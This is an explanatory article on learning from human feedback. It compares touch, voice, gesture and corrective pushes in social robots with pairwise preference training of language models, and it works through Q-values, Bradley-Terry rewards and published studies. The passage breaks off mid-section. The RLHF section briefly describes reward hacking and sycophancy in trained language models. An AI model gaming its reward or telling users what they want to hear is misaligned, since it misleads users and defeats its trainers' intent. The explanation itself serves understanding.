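# Touch, gesture and tone of voice as training signals, compared with the preference training of language models

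## Rewards, preferences and reactions: the basic ideas

Robots, software agents and language models can learn from people's judgements of what they do. Developers of language models mostly collect these judgements as comparisons, in which a person reads two answers and picks the better one. Older work in robotics uses reactions that come to people more readily, such as a stroke, a push, a nod, a sharp word or a smile. Either way, the signal has to change the machine's behaviour, and someone, usually an engineer working in advance, has to decide what the signal means.

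A pet robot chirps while its owner sits beside it, and the owner strokes its back. A sensor registers the pressure, and the robot's software has to work out what to learn from it. The stroke may have been for the chirp, or for a tail wag a second earlier. Researchers call this problem of matching feedback to an earlier action credit assignment. The owner's meaning is also unclear. The stroke may have meant "well done", "go on" or "be quiet", or the owner may simply have a habit of stroking furry things. Each reading calls for a different change in behaviour, but the pressure on the sensor could be the same in all of them.

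### Policy, reward, value and advantage

Most systems of this sort are based on reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a robot or a program) improves by trial and error using a numerical reward. In the notation of *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020), the agent is in a state *s* and takes an action *a*. Its policy, π, is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and π(s, a) is the probability that it picks *a* in *s*. The reward function, R(s, a), assigns a number to each action in each state, and training aims to make the long-run sum of these numbers large.

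A reward only covers the present step. To judge an action properly one also has to count what follows from it, and that is the work of the two value functions:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

V(s) = the average of Q(s, a) over all actions, weighted by π(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the value of being in that state, given how the agent usually behaves. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better an action is than what the agent would usually do in the same state.

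Suppose the pet robot can either chirp or stay silent. If it chirps, the owner strokes it, which gives a reward of 1, and then leaves, and the next state is worth 0. If it stays silent, it gets no reward now, but the owner stays and starts a game, and the next state is worth 2. With γ = 0.9, Q is 1 for chirping and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for staying silent. If the robot chirps half the time, V is 1.4.

| Action | Reward now | Q | Advantage if the robot chirps 50% of the time | Advantage if it chirps 10% of the time |
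|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chirp | 1 | 1.0 | −0.4 | −0.72 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 1.8 | +0.4 | +0.08 |

The action with the higher reward has the lower advantage. In the last column, where silence has become the habit, its advantage falls to 0.08, although its reward and Q are unchanged. So it matters which of these quantities a stroke represents. An owner who strokes the robot for a good habit every time is acting like a reward function, while one who strokes it only when it does better than usual is giving something closer to an advantage. Algorithms for learning from people, including TAMER and COACH, differ in which quantity they take the feedback to represent.

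The program learns in small steps. In Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, it keeps an estimate of Q for each action. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken a fraction α of the way towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. If α is 0.1, the estimate for chirping starts at 0, and the best next action always has a value of 0, a first stroke worth 1 raises the estimate to 0.1 and a second raises it to 0.19. A simulated game can supply millions of such steps, far more than an owner can.

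### Kinds of feedback

The stroke is an example of evaluative feedback, a signal from a person about how good or bad the agent's behaviour was, without showing what to do instead. Najar and Chetouani mainly distinguish demonstration, in which the teacher carries out the task, from advice, which covers teaching signals that don't require the teacher to do the task. They divide advice into guidance, which is about future actions, and feedback, which is about past ones. Saying "Sit" while the robot is standing is an instruction and therefore guidance, while a stroke after it has sat down is feedback.

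A correction rejects what the agent did and also supplies something better. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) gives the example of a person pushing a robot into the correct position, and treats the push as evidence that the altered movement is better than the original. Since a touch can express either a grade or a replacement movement, the software has to determine which it is before learning from it.

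A preference comparison is a person's judgement of which of two outputs is better. For example, the owner watches the robot perform two dances and prefers the second. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) class comparisons as evaluative feedback because they judge behaviour rather than instruct, but they distinguish absolute feedback on a single piece of behaviour from relative feedback on several. An owner who compares dances doesn't need to keep a consistent rating scale from one day to the next. However, the comparison doesn't record how good either dance was, so one is still marked as better when both are dreadful.

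Feedback can also be explicit or implicit. A person gives explicit feedback to influence the agent, for example by pressing a "good" button. Implicit feedback is a reaction that carries information about the agent's behaviour but was not meant to teach it, such as a wince when the robot knocks over a glass. Researchers don't use these terms consistently. Metz and colleagues classify feedback by its form of expression, so they count a deliberate gesture or a spoken complaint as implicit because a program can't use it directly as a number. They put the wince in a separate category for feedback without intent. The definitions used here depend on purpose, so the deliberate gesture is explicit.

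### Why experimenters use buttons

Metz and colleagues describe turning a reaction into a reward as a translation. The input is a measurement, such as a button press, a sound recording or a video of a gesture. The output is a target, meaning the piece of behaviour that the feedback is about, and a feedback value. With a button or slider, the value is simply the setting, and most machine-learning work assumes this easy case. A spoken remark needs at least a sentiment classifier to turn it into −1, 0 or +1. A gesture or facial expression needs a statistical model, which is called a reaction mapping if researchers train it on recorded reactions to estimate reward.

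Buttons appeal to experimenters largely because they remove the problem of recognising the signal. If a robot learns badly from strokes, the sensor may have mistaken a stroke for a slap, or the owner may have meant something other than praise, and the learning curve alone won't show which. With a button, the experimenter knows which signal was given but still has to work out what the person meant by it. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* took this approach, using TAMER to teach a physical robot several behaviours from numeric approval and disapproval.

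But a button press doesn't show which action the person had in mind, and some designs address this through the procedure. In *Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks*, Koert, Kircher and colleagues (2020) tested a robot with 20 inexperienced users. The robot announced its next action so that the person could reject it or suggest another. After the robot acted, the person could rate the action "good", "bad" or "I don't know", which the program stored as 1, −1 and 0. Advice about the next action and ratings of the last one came through separate channels, so there was no need to guess which was which. However, the program also stored a 0 when the person gave no rating, so a 0 could mean either "I don't know" or no response.

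A person pressing a button marked "good" knows what the press means, but a stroke has no such label. Results from buttons are therefore probably closer to a best case for touch and voice than to a prediction of how well they will work.

### Preference training of language models

Researchers mostly use the term "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) for one recipe based on pairwise preferences, as Metz and colleagues point out, although the name could cover everything described so far. The two traditions have diverged enough that Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, lists interactive shaping by people and RLHF as separate families of methods. The RLHF recipe starts from a language model that has already learned from a large body of text and, usually, from example answers that people wrote. It then has three steps.

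First, developers collect comparisons. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a paid labeller marks which is better.

Second, they fit a reward model, a model that learns from these human judgements to predict how good an output is. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The link between the numbers and the labellers' choices is usually the Bradley-Terry formula:

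P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1, the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a labeller prefers A. Equal rewards give 0.5. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' choices more probable. Each comparison adds a penalty of −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B, and the correction to the two rewards is about 2.7 times as strong in the second case. The formula uses only the difference between the rewards, so rewards of 102 and 101 also give 0.73. Comparisons alone therefore can't determine how high a reward must be for an answer to count as good.

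The formula is also an observation model of human behaviour, meaning an assumption about how likely each reaction is, given what the agent did, what the person wants and what state the person is in. It assumes that a labeller's choice depends only on the gap between two rewards and some chance, so it doesn't distinguish a tired or hurried labeller from a fresh one. There is no comparably simple model for the stroke.

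Third, developers train the language model against the reward model. The language model is now the policy, the prompt and the text so far are the state, and the next fragment of text is the action. The reward model scores the finished answer. A penalty term keeps the policy close to the model it started from, because the reward model was trained on only a limited range of answers. A policy that moves far from that range can produce text that scores well but that no labeller would have liked. This is a case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. The comparisons can also introduce a different fault. Labellers who favour answers they already agree with may push the model towards sycophancy, the tendency to say what the user wants to hear instead of what is accurate.

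RLHF therefore avoids the errors of reading a pressure sensor. Credit assignment is also easier, at least for whole answers, because the labeller sees both answers on the screen. The robot pet's owner reacts directly to the robot, moments after it acts, whereas the labeller's judgement reaches the language model only through the reward model, which then scores many answers that no person has read.

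### Two early systems

Learning from everyday reactions is older than RLHF. In *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000), a group based mainly at AT&T Labs, let users of the text-based virtual world LambdaMOO train a program called Cobot. People in LambdaMOO talk by typing and act through "verbs" such as *comfort* or *grin*. Cobot had nine actions it could take on its own initiative, including proposing a topic, introducing two users to each other, starting a word game and saying nothing. Users could respond with *reward* and *punish*, two verbs that existed for training it. Cobot also learned, at a lower weight, from verbs such as *hug* and *spank*, which people already used on one another and which many had used on Cobot long before it could learn from them.

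Cobot credited any feedback that arrived before its next action to its most recent one. It also replied to people who addressed it, but those replies weren't part of the learning, so when a user rewarded a witty reply, the reward went to the most recent word game instead. Cobot kept separate preferences for each user and combined those of whoever was in the room, so that a few keen trainers couldn't control its behavior for everyone.

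Over five months, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, roughly one for every twenty actions. Of these users, 218 gave 20 or fewer, and for most people the learned policy stayed close to random choice. Learning did work for users who kept giving feedback. One of them, who liked a word game called the roll call, gave feedback 594 times, and the policy learned for that user chose roll calls with probability 0.99.

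Yet the average reward fell over time, which in an ordinary reinforcement-learning experiment would mean failure. Isbell and colleagues suggest that users' tastes change as the novelty wears off, and that satisfied users stop giving feedback. Their evidence for the second explanation is that two devoted trainers gave less feedback even as Cobot came to match their preferences. This is suggestive, but it comes from only two people, and Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, attribute the same pattern to boredom or fatigue. Missing feedback looks the same in the log whether the user is satisfied or bored. RLHF data has fewer such gaps because labellers have to answer each comparison.

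Two years later, *Robotic clicker training* (Kaplan, Oudeyer and colleagues, 2002) adapted an animal-training technique to a real pet robot like the one in the opening scene, an enhanced version of Sony's four-legged AIBO. Koert and colleagues count this among the first uses of human feedback as a reward signal. In clicker training, a dog trainer pairs the sound of a small metal clicker with a treat, some 20 to 50 times, until the click alone excites the animal. The trainer can then use the click to mark each small step towards a trick and give the treat only at the end.

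The patent *Training of autonomous robots* describes the robot version. A pat on the head, which a pressure sensor detects, or the word "Bravo" replaces the treat, and the word "good" replaces the click. After "good", the robot tries behaviours close to the one it just performed, following a map of which behaviours can lead to which. After a pat or a "Bravo", it stores the behaviour and waits for a command word to attach to it. To teach digging, the trainer says "good" when the robot sits, keeps quiet when it pushes with both front legs, says "good" again when it lifts its left front paw as if to wave, and says "Bravo" when it digs. In an earlier prototype without this guidance, the trainer had to wait for the robot to sit down by chance before saying "sit", which took too long when there were many behaviours to name.

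Praise has two meanings in this system, "you're getting closer" and "that's it", and the designers gave each its own signal. An owner who hasn't read the manual may use one stroke for both. Even with separate signals, the command word remains ambiguous, since "dig" could name the last movement or the whole routine of sitting, waving and digging. To resolve this, the robot performs the full routine when it hears the word. If no pat or "Bravo" follows, it drops a step and tries again, until the trainer rewards it or only the digging is left.

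## Touch as feedback: stroking, hitting and pushing

Unlike the AIBO trainer, people who use Paro, a therapy robot shaped like a baby harp seal, don't have to learn a procedure. Patients and care-home residents stroke, hold and sometimes hit it, and its software learns from whatever the touch sensors register. Its inventor, Shibata, wrote in a 2007 article that the project began in 1993 with the wish for a robot that could replace therapy animals where allergies, bites or infections rule them out.

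### What Paro learns from a stroke

*Effects of Robot-Assisted Activity for Elderly People and Nurses* (Wada, Shibata and colleagues, 2004) describes the robot's sensors for touch, light, sound and posture, which sit under its white fur. The developers chose an air-bag touch sensor to keep the body soft. Sensors of this kind generally measure the air pressure in a pouch, which rises when a hand presses on it. A stroke should produce a mild, slow change and a blow a sharp spike, although the paper doesn't explain how the software distinguishes them.

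Stroking has a positive value for Paro and beating a negative one. The robot assigns these values to the link between a touch and its behaviour, and gradually shifts towards the behaviour its owner prefers. Wada and colleagues call this reinforcement learning but give no equation or learning rate. According to PARO Robots' product description, Paro remembers its previous action after a stroke and tries to repeat it, and after a hit it tries not to. The simplest interpretation is that each touch gives a reward of +1 or −1 to the most recent action, which is also how Cobot assigned credit.

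Stroking Paro also changes its internal states, which are named after emotions. Their levels change with each touch and then fade. These levels affect how fast the robot moves and how often it repeats a movement, and the designers wanted the result to be hard to predict. An owner who strokes the seal and sees it become livelier therefore can't tell whether it has learned something or is only in a different "mood" for a few minutes.

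The published studies don't show whether Paro did more of what it had been stroked for, because they measured people. Wada and colleagues took Paro to a day centre for the elderly three days a week for five weeks, and chose 23 women aged 73 to 93 to take part. The women rated their mood by pointing to one of 20 drawn faces, where 1 was the happiest. Among the 12 who provided data, the weekly average before meeting Paro ranged from about 5.3 to 3.0, and afterwards it stayed at about 3.0. The researchers also tested urine for signs of stress and gave the nurses a burnout questionnaire. Any learning by Paro would have been hard to see anyway, since up to eight women shared the robot around a table and may have liked different things.

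Shibata mentions "artificial intelligence for learning names and actions" and reports that the developers stroked the fur more than 100,000 times to test its durability, but he gives no test of the learning. These results don't rule out that a seal that learned nothing from being stroked might have cheered people up just as much. A direct test would be fairly easy. One person would stroke Paro after a single chosen movement for several weeks, and the experimenters would count how often this robot and another with its learning switched off made that movement.

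### When a patient hits the robot

Paro's visible response to a blow depends on who is using it. According to *PARO, the Neurological Therapeutic Medical Robot*, a page from AIST, the Japanese research institute where Shibata works, the robot makes no upset movement when a patient with dementia hits it, because a negative reaction could lead to a critical situation for the patient. It does balk when a user with a developmental disorder hits it. AIST gives no reason for this, but the balking is presumably feedback from the robot to the user that hitting is unwelcome.

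The rule for dementia concerns Paro's outward behavior. AIST doesn't say whether Paro, while looking calm, still learns to avoid whatever it happened to do before each blow.

An observation model that scores every blow as −1 would often be mistaken, because it leaves out the state of the person, which the pressure reading doesn't contain. AIST lists violence and verbal abuse among the problems that the robot seal Paro reportedly eases in dementia patients, so some of these patients hit out for reasons that have nothing to do with a robot. A blow from such a patient is weak evidence that the seal's last movement was unwelcome, while the same blow from a healthy owner, just after the seal squealed in their ear, is much stronger evidence. Paro's developers had to account for the person's state themselves, by fitting the robot's reactions to the kind of patient.

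### How software recognises a touch

Paro only needs to distinguish a few kinds of touch. Researchers who want finer distinctions usually cover a surface with a grid of pressure sensors. In *Different Strokes and Different Folks*, Cang, Bucci and colleagues (2015) built a fabric grid for the CuddleBot, a furry robot about the size of a cat. Two layers of conductive stripes cross at right angles, with a resistive fabric and a plastic mesh between them. Pressing on a crossing lowers its electrical resistance. The 10 × 10 grid gives 100 pressure readings, 54 times a second.

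The software then reduces this video to a few numbers, called features. Cang and colleagues start with three for each frame: the total pressure and the horizontal and vertical position of its centre. The horizontal position is

centre = sum of (column number × pressure in that column) / total pressure

If a strip of three columns has pressures of 0, 10 and 30, the centre is (0 + 20 + 90) / 40 = 2.75, close to the third column. If the pressures a moment later are 30, 10 and 0, the centre has moved to 1.25 while the total is still 40, which suggests a stroke. In a pat, the centre stays roughly where it is and the total jumps up and down. Over a two-second window, the program summarises each of the three series with seven statistics, such as the maximum, the mean and the variance, which makes 21 features.

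A classifier turns the features into the name of a gesture. Cang and colleagues used a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree compares the window's features with a series of thresholds, such as whether the variance of the centre is above a certain value, and ends at a gesture. The forest's output is the gesture reached by the most trees. Training sets the thresholds using labelled recordings. Each label is the word the experimenter gave the participant, so "pat" covers whatever participants did when told to pat.

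Two public collections of such recordings have become standard. Jung, Cang and colleagues (2015), in *Touch Challenge '15*, used both for a competition in which other research groups trained classifiers on some people's touches and tested them on other people's.

| | Corpus of Social Touch (CoST) | Human-Animal Affective Robot Touch (HAART) |
|---|---|---|
| Gestures | 14: grab, hit, massage, pat, pinch, poke, press, rub, scratch, slap, squeeze, stroke, tap, tickle | 7: pat, still contact, rub, scratch, stroke, tickle, no touch |
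| Surface | Mannequin arm | Flat or curved pad, bare or under fabric or fur |
| People for training / testing | 21 / 10 | 7 / 3 |
| Accuracy from guessing | 7% | 14% |
| Best accuracy on new people | 61.3% | 70.9% |
| Best earlier result with the same people in training and testing | 64.6% | About 90% |

Jung and colleagues warn against comparing the last two rows directly, because the earlier studies divided the data differently. The HAART classifier also received the person's identity and the type of surface as inputs, and a robot meeting a stranger wouldn't have the person's identity. Still, people clearly touch in their own ways. Cang and colleagues could tell which of ten participants was touching the pad 78.5% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. They call this a "touch signature" and suspect that heaviness of hand is part of it. A robot trained on its owner's touch could therefore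 do better than these figures for strangers, but it would need a training period.

More powerful classifiers haven't removed the difficulty. *Recognizing social touch gestures using recurrent and convolutional neural networks* reports that deep networks were about as accurate as earlier models on two public touch datasets, although they could label gestures in real time, six to nine times a second. Jung and colleagues suggest that the problem may lie in the categories, since competitors using quite different methods confused the same gestures. Scratching and tickling may be one gesture with two names.

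### Errors that turn praise into punishment

Some of these mistakes matter far more than others for a robot that learns from touch. Confusing a rub with a stroke is harmless if both count as praise. But the CoST classifiers also frequently confused hit, pat, slap and tap, a group that includes both friendly and hostile touches. Sony's *Touching aibo* describes a robot dog that has to make a difficult distinction, because petting its back is a compliment and tapping its back is a scolding.

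The higher accuracy on HAART doesn't show that a classifier can tell a pat from a slap, because none of HAART's gestures is a blow. CoST does include blows, and the best result on it for new people was 61.3%. Neither figure shows how often a classifier mistakes a friendly touch for a hostile one, which is the number a designer would most want.

How misread touches affect learning depends on whether the errors are spread evenly. Suppose an owner gives only praise, worth +1, and the sensor reads one touch in five as a blow, worth −1. The average reward is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the robot needs more touches to learn but still learns the right thing. Suppose another owner pats heavily, and the sensor reads three of every four pats as slaps. The average is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, and the robot learns to avoid what this owner likes. More data won't help, because the sensor will misread new pats at the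 same rate. Touch signatures make this a realistic worry, because a classifier with good average accuracy can still fail consistently for one person.

### Recognising the feeling behind a touch

Identifying a gesture doesn't establish what the person feels, and recent studies have tried to detect the feeling directly. In *Touch and Tell*, Ren, Proesmans and colleagues (2024) fitted Pepper, a humanoid robot, with a 5 × 5 pressure grid and a microphone. They asked 28 Chinese participants to convey each of ten emotions, including comfort, confusion and a wish for attention, by touching the robot however they liked for ten seconds. The participants then performed six named gestures: hold, pat, poke, rub, tap and tickle.

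Ren and colleagues trained classifiers on 22 of the participants and tested them on the other six. The best gesture classifier was right 90.74% of the time and the best emotion classifier 40%, compared with 17% and 10% for guessing. The gesture figure probably overstates the method's accuracy, because it is the best of eight models tested on the same six people, and the other seven scored between 73% and 83%. With pressure but no sound, the best results were about 81% for gestures and 37% for emotions.

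The software accounts for only part of the gap between gestures and emotions. In earlier research that Ren and colleagues cite, people who were touched by a stranger recognised the intended emotion about 37.5% of the time. The participants in the Pepper study also differed in how they expressed the same feeling. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency between people, attention scored 0.34, anger 0.23 and surprise 0.01, so a classifier had almost no shared pattern to learn for surprise.

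The classifier often mistook anger for a bid for attention. This would be a problem for a robot that treats touch as feedback, because an angry person is probably unhappy with what the robot is doing, while someone who wants attention may not be. Several participants worried about damaging Pepper when they expressed anger or disgust, so the angry touches in the data may be milder than those of a person who is really angry.

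The location of a touch can give some information about what the person means by it. In *Mapping Embodied Affective Touch Strategies on a Humanoid Robot*, Ren, Eldardeer and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 30 participants who expressed eight emotions and social signals by touching iCub, a child-sized humanoid with sensors over much of its body. Participants first touched the robot anywhere, then only on the arm or only on the torso. They expressed gratitude mostly by touching the hands, and touches on the back, though rare, were especially typical of love and comfort. But anger and attention again looked alike. For both, people were most likely to touch the left upper arm, and they touched the torso more than they did for other emotions.

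The iCub results also show that little carries over from one part of a robot to another. The emotion explained about 2% of the variation in a typical pressure measure on the arm and about 8% on the torso. The pattern of pressure for each emotion also differed between the two regions, so software trained on touches to a robot's arm could misread touches to its chest. Sensors can also miss some informative touches. Those on iCub don't fully cover the back and the face, the two regions where touch rose most above its usual level when people expressed love.

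### What a touch says about behaviour

Even a classifier that identified every gesture and feeling correctly would not show whether the robot had done well. In both emotion studies, the experimenters named a feeling and the participant acted it out on a robot that had done nothing to provoke it. The iCub participants also knew in advance that the robot wouldn't respond. Software can therefore learn from the recordings to recognize an angry touch, but not to identify what the person is angry about.

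The older datasets have the same gap. The HAART gestures come from a "touch dictionary" that Yohanan and MacLean compiled for *The Role of Affective Touch in Human-Robot Interaction* (2011), a study of how people convey nine emotions to a furry robot. They chose its entries for their role in expressing feelings, not in teaching. Research on touch between people links stroking with sadness as well as love and sympathy. A lonely resident who strokes Paro for half an hour may be comforting herself, but the seal's learning rule would still reinforce its latest movement.

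People don't seem to sort touches by approval either. In *Clustering Social Touch Gestures for Human-Robot Interaction*, Abou Chahine, Vasquez and colleagues (2023) had people group 36 touch words by similarity and analysed the answers of 45 participants. They found nine clusters, which they named social touch, romantic affection, caregiving affection, hand contact, aggression, forceful press, functional movement, nervous contact and contact without movement. No cluster means "well done" or "don't do that". The participants were sorting words on a screen, with no robot behaviour to approve of, so the study doesn't rule out that touch can express approval or disapproval. It does suggest that this meaning comes mostly from the situation, which a grid of pressure sensors doesn't record.

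A better dataset would record, for each touch, what the robot had just done and what the person says they meant by the touch. Without the person's explanation, a designer who treats affection as praise is making an assumption, even if the system recognizes affection accurately.

### Pushes as corrections

Some touches show a robot the movement a person wants. An aibo owner can teach the robot dog a trick by pressing its paw pads and moving its front legs. Similarly, if a robot arm is carrying a cup across a table and a person thinks it is too high, pressing the arm down shows it where to go. An ordinary controller treats the push as a disturbance. The arm may give way for safety, but it returns to its planned path once the person lets go, and it will make the same mistake next time.

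The alternative is to treat the push as information about what the arm should be aiming for. This is the idea of Bajcsy and colleagues' *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017). The robot scores each possible path by a weighted sum of features and follows the path with the highest score. Here there are two features, the cup's average height above the table and the length of the path:

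score = w₁ × height + w₂ × length

A push lasts only a moment, while the features describe a whole path. The software therefore has to construct a corrected path first, for example by bending the planned one in the direction of the push and smoothing the result. It then shifts each weight by the difference between the two paths:

new weight = old weight + α × (feature of corrected path − feature of original path)

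The learning rate α sets the size of the step. Suppose the arm starts with w₁ = 0, so height doesn't matter, and w₂ = −1, so shorter paths are better. The first push lowers the average height from 0.5 to 0.3 metres and lengthens the path from 1.0 to 1.1 metres. With α = 1, the update adds these differences, −0.2 and +0.1, to the weights, giving w₁ = −0.2 and w₂ = −0.9.

| | Weights (height, length) | Score of original path | Score of corrected path |
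|---|---|---|---|
| Before any push | 0, −1 | −1.00 | −1.10 |
| After one push | −0.2, −0.9 | −1.00 | −1.05 |
| After two identical pushes | −0.4, −0.8 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| After three identical pushes | −0.6, −0.7 | −1.00 | −0.95 |

If these were the only two paths, the arm would switch to the lower one after the third push. With α = 3 it would switch after the first, but then an accidental bump would have just as much influence. The arm also now gives a better score to any path that keeps the cup low, including on routes where nobody has pushed the arm.

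The rule closely resembles the preference training in the previous section. Preference training would treat the corrected path as the winner of a comparison with the original and use the Bradley-Terry formula to turn their scores into P, the current probability of choosing the corrected path. The adjustment that raises this probability is the same difference in features, multiplied by 1 − P. Before the first push, P is about 0.48, so the adjustment is about half as large as in the simple rule. It shrinks further as the robot's scores come to favor the person's corrections.

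A push is so informative because it has a direction. If the person had slapped the arm instead, the robot would have learned only that something about its path was bad. It would then have had to try higher, lower, longer and shorter paths and wait for a reaction to each. Even if it changed only one feature at a time, ten features would give it twenty directions to try. The push gives a difference for every feature at once. The person pushing the arm also creates the better option, whereas in an ordinary preference comparison they can only choose between options that someone else has supplied.

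A push can still be ambiguous. In the example, the weight on length moved from −1 to −0.7, so the arm now penalizes detours less. The person may not have wanted that, since the longer path was a side effect of pressing the cup down. One remedy is to update only the weight whose feature changed most. After three pushes, the weights are then −0.6 on height and −1 on length, and the lower path still scores better, at −1.28 against −1.30. This remedy assumes that each push is meant to correct one feature, and it depends on the units. If the software measured length in centimetres and height in metres, length would appear to have changed most, and the software would update the wrong weight. And if the person was correcting something for which the robot has no feature, the software changes the weights of whichever features happened to change along with it.

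The rule also can't distinguish a lasting preference from a passing one. If someone presses the cup down only because a guest is sitting across the table today, the arm will still carry cups low from then on. A push also doesn't specify how low the cup should be, so the person has to keep pushing until the path is right. When they stop, the difference in features is zero and the learning ends, but the same happens if they give up before the path is right.

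A push also demands more of the person than a stroke does. They have to be within reach, strong enough to move the machine and able to see what a better movement would look like. Even then, pushing works only for behaviour that a hand can reshape, so Paro's owner can use it to reposition the flipper but not to change the cry. Pushing can only correct a movement, so a person who wants to show approval when the arm carries the cup perfectly needs some other signal, such as a pat.

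## Tone of voice, gesture, face and brain signals as feedback

People can react to a robot from a distance. They may praise it in a warm voice, give it a thumbs-up or wince when it drops a cup, and a microphone or camera can record these reactions. Electrodes on the scalp can pick up responses that nobody else in the room could see. People control some of these signals more than others, since they often wince without meaning to but rarely give a thumbs-up by accident.

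Deliberate signals are easier to interpret, but people tire of giving them. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, had people train a video-game character with two keys and found that they pressed the keys far less often as training went on. Facial expressions and tone of voice are appealing as feedback because people may keep reacting after they stop pressing buttons.

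### Tone of voice

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) suggest in *DQN-TAMER* that a robot pet could use its owner's voice as feedback. Besides words, the voice carries prosody, which is the melody, loudness and rhythm that a transcript leaves out. A system can measure two parts of prosody, pitch and energy, fairly simply. Pitch is the number of times per second that the sound wave of a vowel repeats, so a wave that repeats every 5 milliseconds has a pitch of 200 hertz. Energy is the average of the squared signal over a short stretch of sound, and it rises with loudness.

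Repeating both measurements many times a second gives two curves for each utterance. Software can summarise each curve by its average, range and slope, as it does with pressure readings from a touch sensor. A classifier trained on labelled recordings then uses the summary to label the utterance "approval" or "prohibition", which the system stores as +1 or −1. A drawn-out "good boy" with a swooping pitch should be easy to tell from a short, low "no". But people probably speak less expressively to a vacuum cleaner than to a puppy, so a classifier trained on exaggerated examples may make more mistakes.

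Voices also differ in ways that have nothing to do with approval. A pitch of 200 hertz is high for many men and ordinary for many women. A rise from 120 to 180 hertz and a rise from 220 to 330 hertz sound like the same melodic step, although the first is 60 hertz and the second 110. Engineers can remove this difference by measuring changes in semitones:

rise in semitones = 12 × log₂(new pitch / old pitch)

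Both rises are about 7 semitones. Energy needs a correction too, because sound weakens with distance. A scolding from across the room may be quieter at the microphone than praise from beside it.

A robot that understands speech doesn't necessarily use tone of voice, gesture or facial expression. In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes in a Learning from Demonstration Task*, Hayes, Moosaei and Riek (2016) asked 11 people to teach a small humanoid robot the Hokey Pokey, a children's dance. After each attempt, the robot asked whether it had danced correctly, and the person had to answer "affirmative" or "negative". One participant later remarked that they had changed their inflection on "affirmative" and the robot hadn't reacted. The software recognised only the word, so it couldn't use the inflection as feedback.

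A system that used both words and tone would need a rule for cases where they conflict, such as when someone says "great" in an angry voice. Researchers have faced a similar problem when combining speech with gesture.

### Combining speech and gesture

In *Multi-modal Integration of Dynamic Audiovisual Patterns for an Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenario* (2016), Cruz, Parisi and colleagues taught a humanoid robot to clean a table with a sponge, moving a cup out of the way. A trainer could give it seven pieces of advice by voice, gesture or both: get, drop, clean, abort, go left, go right and go home. This is guidance rather than feedback, but the method of combining voice and gesture would work for evaluative signals too.

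Each channel produces a label and a confidence. For speech, Google's voice search returns its ten most likely transcriptions, and the program compares the sounds in each one with those in the seven commands. It counts the sounds it would have to add, remove or replace to turn one into the other. If the transcription is "go lift", one of the six sounds in "go left" is wrong, so the confidence is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. For gestures, a depth camera tracks the hands, and a neural network classifies the gesture several times a second. The confidence is the share of the last five classifications that agree, so four matching classifications give 0.8.

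The program then combines the two confidences into a number φ. If the labels match, φ is the sum of the confidences. If they differ, φ is the gap between them, and the more confident channel supplies the label. The merged confidence is

merged confidence = ln(1 + φ) / ln 3

where dividing by ln 3 keeps the result between 0 and 1. The robot ignores advice with a merged confidence of 0.25 or less, a threshold that worked better than 0, 0.5 or 0.75.

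| Speech | Gesture | φ | Merged confidence | Robot's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get, 0.8 | Get, 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.80 | Follows "get" |
| Get, 0.8 | Get, 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.63 | Follows "get" |
| Get, 0.8 | Drop, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.17 | Ignores both |
| Get, 0.8 | Drop, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.43 | Follows "get" |

When the channels disagree, one channel's confidence therefore has to exceed the other's by about 0.32 before the robot acts on it. As the second row shows, a weak gesture lowers the merged confidence below the 0.8 that speech had alone, even when the gesture agrees with the speech. This doesn't change the robot's behaviour with a threshold as low as 0.25, but it would with a strict one.

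Cruz and colleagues tested the method offline with recorded advice, which reached the learner on about 30% of steps. Finishing the task earned a reward of 1, and each step before that carried a penalty of 0.01. With speech or gesture alone, the average reward levelled off at about 0.3 after more than 200 practice runs. With both, it passed 0.3 in fewer than 200 runs and levelled off at about 0.4. The recordings came from a trainer who repeated each piece of advice four times, and the speech and gesture recognisers were already very accurate on them, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well the method would work in a noisy kitchen or with an unfamiliar user.

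The rule also treats every conflict as a recognition error. That makes sense for "get" and "drop", because the trainer presumably wants only one of them. If the same rule combined words with tone, a sarcastic "great" would count as a mistake by one of the recognisers. The robot would then discard it, or take it as praise if the word was much clearer than the tone.

### Gestures whose meaning the robot learns

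The programmers in Hamburg decided in advance what each gesture meant, and the trainer had to learn those meanings. A robot could instead learn what a person's gestures mean, but it would then need another signal that it can already interpret.

Alonso (2019), in *Learning User Preferences via Reinforcement Learning with Spatial Interface Valuing*, applied this idea to a problem with artificial hands, which often make the wearer cycle through a list of grips. In his simulation, an arm has to choose one of four grips for a small or large object and then move forward to grasp it. A tracking device measures how far the user has rolled their right hand. A range of angles around thumbs-up gives +1 and every other angle gives −1, so a hand lying flat on the table counts as a thumbs-down.

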